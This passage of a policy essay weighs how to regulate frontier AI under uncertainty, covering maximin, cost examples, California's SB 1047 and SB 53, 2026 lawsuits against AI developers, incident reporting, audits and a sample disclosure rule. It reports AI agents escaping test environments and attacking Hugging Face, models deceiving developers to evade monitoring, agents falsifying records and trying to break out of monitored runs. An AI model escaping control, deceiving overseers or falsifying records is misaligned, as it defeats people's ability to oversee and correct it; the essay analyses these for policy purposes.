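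The criticism of the milestones is fair, because if nobody says in advance how much evidence would justify a restriction, opponents can always say there isn't enough yet. But the two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, since both would start with rules that produce information and wait for better evidence before imposing most restrictions.

Critics such as Thierer and ICLE have more reason to worry that reporting duties will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the reports persuaded policymakers, which is what evidence is for. Their answer holds if policymakers read the reports carefully, but a developer could reasonably fear that they will treat a long list of minor incidents as proof of danger.

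### Guarding against the worst case

A government could also stop comparing expected gains and losses and follow the maximin rule, choosing the policy whose worst possible result is least bad. Suppose that a new technology has a 99% chance of bringing society $1 trillion and a 1% chance of costing it $10 trillion. Its expected value is a gain of $890 billion, but a government following maximin would ban it, because the worst result of a ban is to gain nothing.

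Cass Sunstein, the former head of OIRA, considers maximin a terrible general rule for regulation, for roughly this reason. But in *Maximin* (2020), he finds it attractive in some conditions. Sometimes the worst case is so bad, or likely enough, that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would also favour preventing it. The rule may also make sense if the probabilities have a fat tail, or if nobody can assign probabilities. In the example, an analyst needs the 1% to calculate the $890 billion.

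Sunstein adds that maximin becomes much less attractive if removing the danger would be very expensive or would sacrifice very large gains. He also warns that some technologies offer "miracles", extraordinary benefits with a low or unknown probability. One frontier model might help someone make a virus, while another might help scientists cure a common cancer. If regulators may act on the first possibility without assigning it a probability, critics can ask to treat the second the same way.

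A safety rule can have its own worst case. If a freeze in one country let a less careful developer elsewhere build the most powerful models, the freeze might cause the disaster it was meant to prevent. Maximin gives no reason to prefer one policy over another when the worst outcome of both is catastrophe. It is more useful for choosing precautions that cost little and preserve most of the benefits, but those are also the easiest to justify without it.

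### What each mistake would cost

Invented numbers make the four positions easier to compare. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the next generation of models is dangerous. If it is, each year without a rule brings a 10% chance of a $100 billion disaster. A rule would remove the danger but cost $2 billion a year. Research will show within a year whether the models are dangerous.

Waiting a year has an expected cost of $1 billion (10% × 10% × $100 billion), half the cost of acting now. Small changes to the example can reverse this result.

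| Change to the example | Cost of waiting a year | Cost of acting now | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 billion | $2 billion | Wait |
| In the dangerous case, the yearly chance is 30% | $3 billion | $2 billion | Act |
| The disaster would cost $1 trillion | $10 billion | $2 billion | Act |
| The rule lasts ten years even if the models are safe | $1 billion | $18.2 billion | Wait |
| The disaster would cost $1 trillion and the rule lasts ten years | $10 billion | $18.2 billion | Wait |

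The $18.2 billion consists of $2 billion for the first year and $16.2 billion for the 90% chance of paying for nine more years of a useless rule. ICLE's case therefore depends heavily on its claim that rules are hard to reverse. Some are, but Colorado replaced its AI statute before it took effect, and the FCC changed its net neutrality rules with almost every change of president. Repealing a rule doesn't bring back a start-up that closed because of it, but nobody can bring back the victims of a disaster either, or recall a stolen model once copies are circulating.

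Waiting is also more dangerous if the risk grows quickly. A yearly risk that stays at 0.1% adds up to about 0.5% over five years. If the risk starts at 0.1% and doubles every year, the total is about 3%, and more than half of that comes in the final year. A learning period that suits a slowly changing technology might be far too long for frontier AI.

The example also assumes that research will settle the matter with or without a rule. If researchers need information that developers will disclose only when the law requires it, the regulator will know no more after a year of waiting and will have to make the same choice again. Testing a model usually costs its developer less than it would cost a government to find out about the model from outside.

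During California's investigation of OpenAI, the company told the state attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. METR had counted only 44 cases of misbehavior by agents from all the leading developers combined. The two counts may define an incident differently, but the gap is large enough to suggest that public information is a poor guide to what developers know. Developers also know most about their compliance costs, so they are in a good position to supply evidence on both those costs and the risks.

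Suppose instead that a light rule costs $5 million a year and removes only 5% of the danger. In the original example, it would prevent $50 million of expected harm in the first year. Its expected cost would be $45.5 million even if it lasted ten years, so acting now would be slightly cheaper than waiting. But if the rule also deterred investment worth $50 million a year to society, it would cost more than it saved.

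Supporters and opponents of light rules therefore disagree mainly about investment, and the evidence that such rules deter frontier developers is weak. By August 2026, California had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital that year, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). SB 53 had been in force since January, so the law hadn't made investors abandon the state.

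### When learning favours delay

ICLE uses option value as an argument for delaying regulation, but the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman use similar reasoning to argue for delaying the use of a new technology. Their model in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) works roughly as follows:

1. A new technology raises productivity faster than the old one but may cause a disaster, and nobody knows whether it will.
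2. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that the technology is safe.
3. If a disaster happens, some industries that adopted the technology can't switch back, so they go on causing damage.
4. The more productive the technology has become, the more damage it does.

Under these assumptions, society should adopt the technology slowly at first and faster as confidence grows. To illustrate how confidence grows, using invented numbers, suppose there is an even chance that the technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous one would have a 20% chance of causing a disaster each year. After five years without a disaster, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 25%, so an industry that waited until then would face about half the original risk when deciding whether to adopt it.

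Society should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly if the damage it could cause grows in proportion to its productivity. Faster improvement increases the future damage from an irreversible mistake by more than it increases the benefits lost by waiting now. Without regulation, companies would adopt the technology too quickly because they don't pay for all the damage they might cause. Restricting every industry equally would help but usually wouldn't be enough, because industries differ in how much damage they could do and how easily they could switch back to older technology.

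In the model, there is no reason to wait if every industry could switch back at once. Delay also makes less sense if people learn about a technology only by using it. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that learning comes with time rather than wider use, but a hospital can't discover how a diagnostic system fails with real patients without using it. Society could learn about such technologies by starting with uses where mistakes are small and reversible.

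Learning about frontier AI probably combines both. Tests and research on existing models can produce evidence while a company delays its next model, but some failures appear only when many people use a model. The assumption about quiet years fits frontier AI less well, because it treats the technology's danger as fixed and gradually discovered, whereas a new AI model may be dangerous even if every earlier one was safe.

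Acemoglu and Lensman also studied when industries should adopt a technology, not whether developers should be allowed to build it. Their result supports caution about putting AI in charge of a power grid more directly than it supports a limit on training. The result could still apply to training if a model might escape or be stolen before its developer decided to release it.

### Newsom's veto of SB 1047

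California had to choose between the two kinds of delay in September 2024, when SB 1047 reached Governor Newsom. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing such harm. The attorney general would still have had to prove a violation in court, but developers would have had to assess the danger before release.

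Several California members of Congress, led by Zoe Lofgren, wrote to Newsom urging him to reject the bill. They argued that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties (quoted in Casper et al.).

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. He agreed that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action". But he objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, although small, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to basic uses of a large model, regardless of whether the setting was risky. He wanted a law based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do and how they are developing.

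Newsom's request was therefore more reasonable than a demand for proof that AI had already killed people. Researchers could have compared large and small models, which would have helped the legislature decide which models the bill should cover. But Newsom didn't say what results would have satisfied him. The bill's supporters had to persuade one official who could set his own standard of proof, and they couldn't appeal to a court if he set it too high.

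Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The new law left out SB 1047's limits on release and its requirement that developers be able to shut down their models. No AI catastrophe happened in between, so the delay seems to have done the public little harm. But a single year is very little evidence that Newsom judged the danger correctly.

### The suit to freeze frontier AI

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or releasing new models. Athrappully (2026), in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*, reports that the requested order would cover any system more capable than the company's current best. The plaintiffs include the consumer group Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI.

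The nonprofits suing AI companies rely on California's unfair competition law and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, a harm to the health or property of the community. A private plaintiff can use this law only after losing money or property. According to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the nonprofits may meet this first requirement.

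They then have to prove their case, and much of their evidence comes from the companies. They cite attacks by AI agents and executives' public warnings, including Amodei's estimate of a 1 in 4 chance that AI's future goes very badly. Athrappully reports that they also cite an Anthropic filing of November 10, which warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The companies can't easily call the danger imaginary after making these statements. But Amodei's estimate covers AI's future in general, not the next model from each of five companies.

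California judges considering a preliminary order weigh the plaintiffs' chance of winning against the harm each side would suffer in the meantime, and strength on one factor can make up for weakness on the other. The size of the possible disaster therefore helps the nonprofits. The companies can point to large and more certain losses, since Anthropic alone has promised to buy hundreds of billions of dollars of computing capacity. Lawyers were sceptical that anyone could sue to prevent an AI catastrophe even before the nonprofits filed their case, according to Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*.

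The state's own suit against OpenAI, filed four days later, is easier to prove because it starts from the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped the testing environment. Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them. OpenAI replied that Bonta had singled it out over a problem every major developer has found, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

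Bonta also claims that nobody knows the risk of future harm because OpenAI has not been open enough. He is in effect asking the court to count the missing evidence against the company that holds it. A company's failure to share evidence is a good reason to order disclosure, but a much weaker reason to assume the worst about what the evidence would show.

The nonprofits would have an easier task in Congress, which could freeze frontier development without proving that a catastrophe was likely, at least under the rational-basis test. UA.News' *US lawsuit seeks to halt development of new AI models* reports that one of them, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, has called on the new Congress to begin with such a freeze. It also reports that all four want the court to impose a freeze until the companies prove that their technology is under human control. If the nonprofits won, the burden of proof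 would shift from them to the developers. Unless the court defined control, the developers might never be able to prove they had it, just as safety advocates may never be able to prove in advance that a catastrophe is coming.

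## Can a rule be designed to produce the evidence it lacks?

Shifting the burden of proof determines who loses when evidence is missing, but it doesn't produce evidence. A rule can produce some if lawmakers write it so that companies and officials collect useful data while carrying it out. The break-even formula requires four numbers that nobody has for frontier AI: the chance of a disaster, the share of that risk the rule removes, the cost of compliance and the social cost of lost investment. Many of the proposed designs would mainly improve the estimate of compliance costs, which usually affects the result least.

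### Incident and near-miss reports

An official who knew how often AI models nearly caused disasters could make a better estimate of the chance of a real one. California, New York and Illinois all require developers to report incidents, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that Illinois closely follows the other two states' definitions. But the definition leaves out most near misses. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a critical safety incident is one of the following:

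- someone gains access to, changes or steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The clause on catastrophic risk also covers property damage above $1 billion, even if nobody is hurt. Below that amount, only the clause on deception covers events without injuries, and it excludes tests designed to provoke the deception. If a thief copied a frontier model's weights and no harm followed, the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident.

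A report has to give the date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies. It doesn't have to explain which safeguard failed or how much people were using the model. If incidents rose from 10 to 20 in a year, officials couldn't tell whether the models had become less safe or people had just used them twice as much.

Developers may also avoid looking for incidents they would have to report. Aviation regulators dealt with a similar problem by having NASA, which can't punish pilots, collect confidential reports of near misses. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty.

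Large developers must also send California's emergency office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These summaries could be valuable evidence, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. But they contain the developers' own judgements, and the public can't see them.

The incident reports are also confidential, although state officials may share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). SB 53 requires the emergency office to publish anonymised totals every year from January 2027, and Illinois must publish its first by January 1, 2029. As of December 2026, no state was due to publish totals, and the main public data under these laws were the safety frameworks and model reports that developers wrote themselves.

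The totals may not be very informative. With only a handful of companies covered, even an anonymous figure could reveal which one had an accident. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the Illinois report must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. Illinois could also receive fewer reports, because the Illinois General Assembly's text lets developers comply by following an equivalent federal standard, even one that doesn't require them to report to Illinois.

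### Independent audits

An auditor can find out whether a company follows its own safety framework. Audits would help estimate how many developers take new precautions because of a rule, which partly determines the share of risk the rule removes. They wouldn't show whether the precautions work, since a developer can follow an ineffective plan.

Of the three states, only Illinois requires audits. They begin in 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later, according to Levi and colleagues. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that an earlier version of the California bill would have required audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed the requirement.

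The Illinois auditor must have access to unredacted documents, and the audit report must describe any important departure from the law's requirements and recommend improvements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor, who may hope to be hired again the next year.

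Auditors could also check how many incidents developers miss. Suppose a developer has reported 60 serious incidents. Auditors search a random sample of its records and find 20 incidents, 15 of which the developer had reported. The developer seems to report about three-quarters of its incidents, so the true total is probably around 80. This method fails if the developer and the auditors overlook the same incidents, for example because an AI agent has falsified the records. The Illinois law doesn't specifically require auditors to look for unreported incidents, so the state would have to ask them to.

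The audits will produce one reliable cost figure, the amount auditors bill. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law, which suggests that the company didn't expect the audits to be ruinously expensive.

### Evidence statements and regular reviews

Ramaswamy and Perault, the two a16z writers who think judges lack the data to weigh state AI laws, want every state AI bill to come with a statement of the evidence. The statement would cover three subjects:

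- the expected burden, including compliance costs and effects on prices and product quality, with ranges and assumptions;
- the harm the bill addresses, how often it happens now, how much the bill should reduce it and how uncertain this is;
- the milder options that legislators considered, and why they rejected them.

For a frontier safety bill, the entry for the harm's frequency would be zero so far, and the expected reduction would be a guess. Writing the guess down would still be useful. If legislators predicted that a law would make four developers adopt new safeguards and only one did, a later review could show that legislators had overestimated its effect.

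Ramaswamy and Perault also want a government office like OIRA to run reviews every six to twelve months. Reviewers could count staff hours over that period, but it is far too short to observe a change in the rate of disasters. Even after four years without a disaster, they couldn't tell a 1% yearly risk from a 0.1% one, so counting disasters wouldn't show whether a rule was excellent or useless.

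One proposal is for companies to report their costs voluntarily, with an anonymous federal website for those that fear reprisals. The companies with the highest costs or the strongest objections would be the most likely to respond, and nobody could check an anonymous figure. Companies that support a rule might understate its cost, especially if it burdens their competitors more. A mandatory report of staff hours and outside fees, with auditors checking a sample, would be more reliable. It should count only the work that the rule adds, since some developers wrote safety frameworks before any law required them.

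Another proposal would have OIRA analyse state laws that the Attorney General or the Commerce Secretary considers potentially too burdensome. This would produce data, but mostly about laws the administration already dislikes. Courts would get a more balanced record if OIRA chose the laws at random or studied every state law on frontier AI.

Ramaswamy and Perault also suggest that states regularly publish the number of AI companies, the amount of investment and how concentrated the market is. These figures would show a fall in investment after a rule took effect, but not whether the rule caused it.

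### Innovation assessments and sunset clauses

The ICLE proposals deal more directly with lost investment. ICLE wants the White House to revise Circular A-4 so that agencies must assess how an AI rule would affect new companies, competition and America's position relative to other countries. An agency would then have to consider the largest unknown in a rule's costs before issuing it. But its economists would have to base their forecast on the same weak studies of privacy law and start-ups that everyone else uses. The requirement also wouldn't apply to state legislatures, which have passed the only frontier AI laws in the country.

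ICLE also proposes that Congress give every new AI regulation either a sunset clause or a mandatory periodic review. A sunset clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless its supporters win a vote to renew it, whereas a rule that only faces review stays in force unless its opponents win a vote to end it. Evidence about rare disasters will probably still be unclear after five years, so the choice between the two largely determines in advance whether a rule survives.

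A sunset clause can also deter investment. A developer planning a data centre that will run for ten years wants to know which rules will apply in year six. ICLE itself credits the growth of commercial spaceflight partly to the "stable and predictable regulatory environment" that Congress gave investors, although the ban on passenger safety rules was temporary too. A review with published criteria creates less uncertainty, because investors can predict which results would change the rule.

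Postponing a rule doesn't produce evidence about it either. Colorado delayed its general AI law by five months and then replaced it before it took effect, according to the National Law Review. Companies may have spent money preparing for the original law, but nobody could see whether it reduced discrimination or drove anyone away.

### Pilots and sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, selected companies operate under modified rules for a limited time while officials record the results. Ramaswamy and Perault support such experiments, as does ICLE. A sandbox can show how much it costs to comply with a rule and how often ordinary failures happen with and without it.

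Sandboxes are less useful for frontier AI. Companies that volunteer may be more careful than the rest, and the harm from a stolen model or an engineered virus wouldn't be confined to the sandbox. The effect on investment would also be hard to see, because a company is unlikely to change a ten-year plan for a two-year exemption.

An experiment inside each company would avoid some of these problems. A developer could add a new monitoring system to a random half of its isolated test runs. If agents tried to break out in 200 of 10,000 ordinary runs but only 100 of 10,000 monitored ones, the difference would almost certainly not be due to chance. This would be good evidence that the monitoring worked in tests, but it might work less well against more capable models or agents that could tell when they were being monitored.

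### Waiting until AI can do the paperwork

O'Keefe and Frazier, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, propose that some duties should begin only once AI can do most of the compliance work, a condition they call an automatability trigger. Their example is a bill that would penalise anyone who exported certain powerful models without permission. It would cover models that made it much easier or cheaper for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen.

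The duties would begin one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test for such models existed. The test would have to be wrong no more than 1% of the time in either direction, cost at most $10,000 per model, be available to every company on fair terms, and produce a summary that people could easily check. The 1% and $10,000 figures are only illustrations.

This design would cap one part of the compliance cost before a rule took effect, so regulators wouldn't have to estimate it. It would also encourage companies to develop cheaper tests. But it provides no evidence about the chance of a disaster, and it can't limit the cost of a mandatory delay.

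O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that the duties might start too late if dangerous capabilities arrived before the automated test. They also expect the savings to be hard to define and measure. The 1% error limit would be hard to verify. To be 95% confident that a test misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, an evaluator would have to try it on about 300 known dangerous models without a single miss. There are far fewer than 300 independently developed models that can help a beginner make a pathogen, and deliberately creating them would be dangerous.

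The trigger suits tests that smaller companies can't afford. It would do little for SB 53, because the compliance costs are already tiny compared with the revenue of the companies subject to its main duties.

### What the state laws already contain

The three state laws will produce much more evidence about safety than about costs:

| Design | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois' SB 315 |
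|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Yearly official report | From 2027 | Yes, by the new oversight office | From 2029 |
| Recommendations for changing the law | On which models and developers it covers | Not a main feature | On any part of the law |
| Required report on compliance costs or investment | No | Apparently not | No |

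Illinois officials could discuss costs in their yearly report, which may include any developments relevant to the law's purposes. Illinois also requires large developers to register and pay a fee, which will at least show how many companies the law covers. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the House passed the bill 110 to 0, so a lack of political support doesn't explain why it contains so little about costs.

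The laws also provide no good comparison group. All three use the same revenue threshold for their main duties, and a developer can't easily avoid one state's law by moving to another, because its models are available in both. A legislature could create a comparison by starting a new duty for some developers a year before the others. If eight developers were split into two groups of four, the chance that the early group had the four best results by luck alone would be 1 in 70, but it would rise to 1 in 10 that the early group had the best results if there were only five developers, split into groups of two and three. The developers would also learn from each other, which would hide some of the rule's effect.

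### A sample disclosure rule

A legislature could combine the better parts of these designs in one rule. The rule would apply to the same large developers as SB 53 and require confidential reports of near misses as well as actual harm. Near misses would include any theft of a model's weights, unauthorised access to another organisation's computers, escape from an isolated test or falsified safety record. The numbers below are illustrative, and the legislature should set its own before the first results arrive.

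**Before the rule starts.** The regulator collects a year of past records from each developer:

- staff hours and outside fees spent on safety reporting;
- the number of hours that AI agents ran, and the near misses that auditors find in a random sample of those records;
- spending plans and release dates that the company's board approved before legislators introduced the bill.

Using old board plans makes it harder for a company to invent a project and then blame the rule for its cancellation.

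Incident reporting starts for every developer at once, because delaying it could be dangerous. The regulator compares each company's near misses per million agent hours with that company's past rate. It also compares reported incidents with those that auditors find, since better reporting could raise the official count even while safety improves. Auditors visit a randomly chosen half of the companies in the first year and the other half in the second. When a developer adds a safeguard because of a report, it first tries the safeguard on a random half of its isolated test runs.

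To assess the rule's effect on investment, the regulator compares actual spending and release dates with the old plans. A developer that blames the rule for a change has to provide documents from the time of the decision. The regulator can also make a rough comparison with companies just below the revenue threshold, but there may be only one or two of them.

**Which results would change the rule.** The regulator publishes these criteria on the first day:

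| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Developers reported less than 75% of the near misses that auditors found | Require more frequent audits and raise penalties |
| The rate of near misses, corrected for missed reports, rises by half for two years in a row | Consider requiring specific safeguards |
| A safeguard at least halves near misses in random trials at two or more developers | Consider requiring it at all of them |
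| Extra compliance costs exceed $50 million a year across the industry | Remove the most expensive questions unless officials can show how they used the answers |
| Documents show that the rule delayed a release by more than 30 days or caused a company to cancel a project | Change the requirement responsible, unless the delay prevented a serious danger |
| After three years, no developer or official has changed a safeguard because of a report | Repeal the rule |

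The table omits periods without a disaster because they would justify neither repealing the rule nor claiming that it worked. The $50 million limit is the expected yearly benefit of reducing the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by 1 in 2,000. If costs reached that limit, officials would have to explain why they thought the rule reduced the chance that much.

The regulator publishes the rule's costs after one year and reviews the whole rule every three years. It also holds a special review within 60 days of any incident that harms an outside organisation. The rule stays in force unless the legislature changes it, but the legislature has to vote on the regulator's recommendations.

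California can no longer collect a clean baseline for SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Illinois can still collect one for its audits, because they don't begin until 2028. If Illinois officials sampled developers' records and costs during 2027, they could later compare the same companies before and after their first audit.
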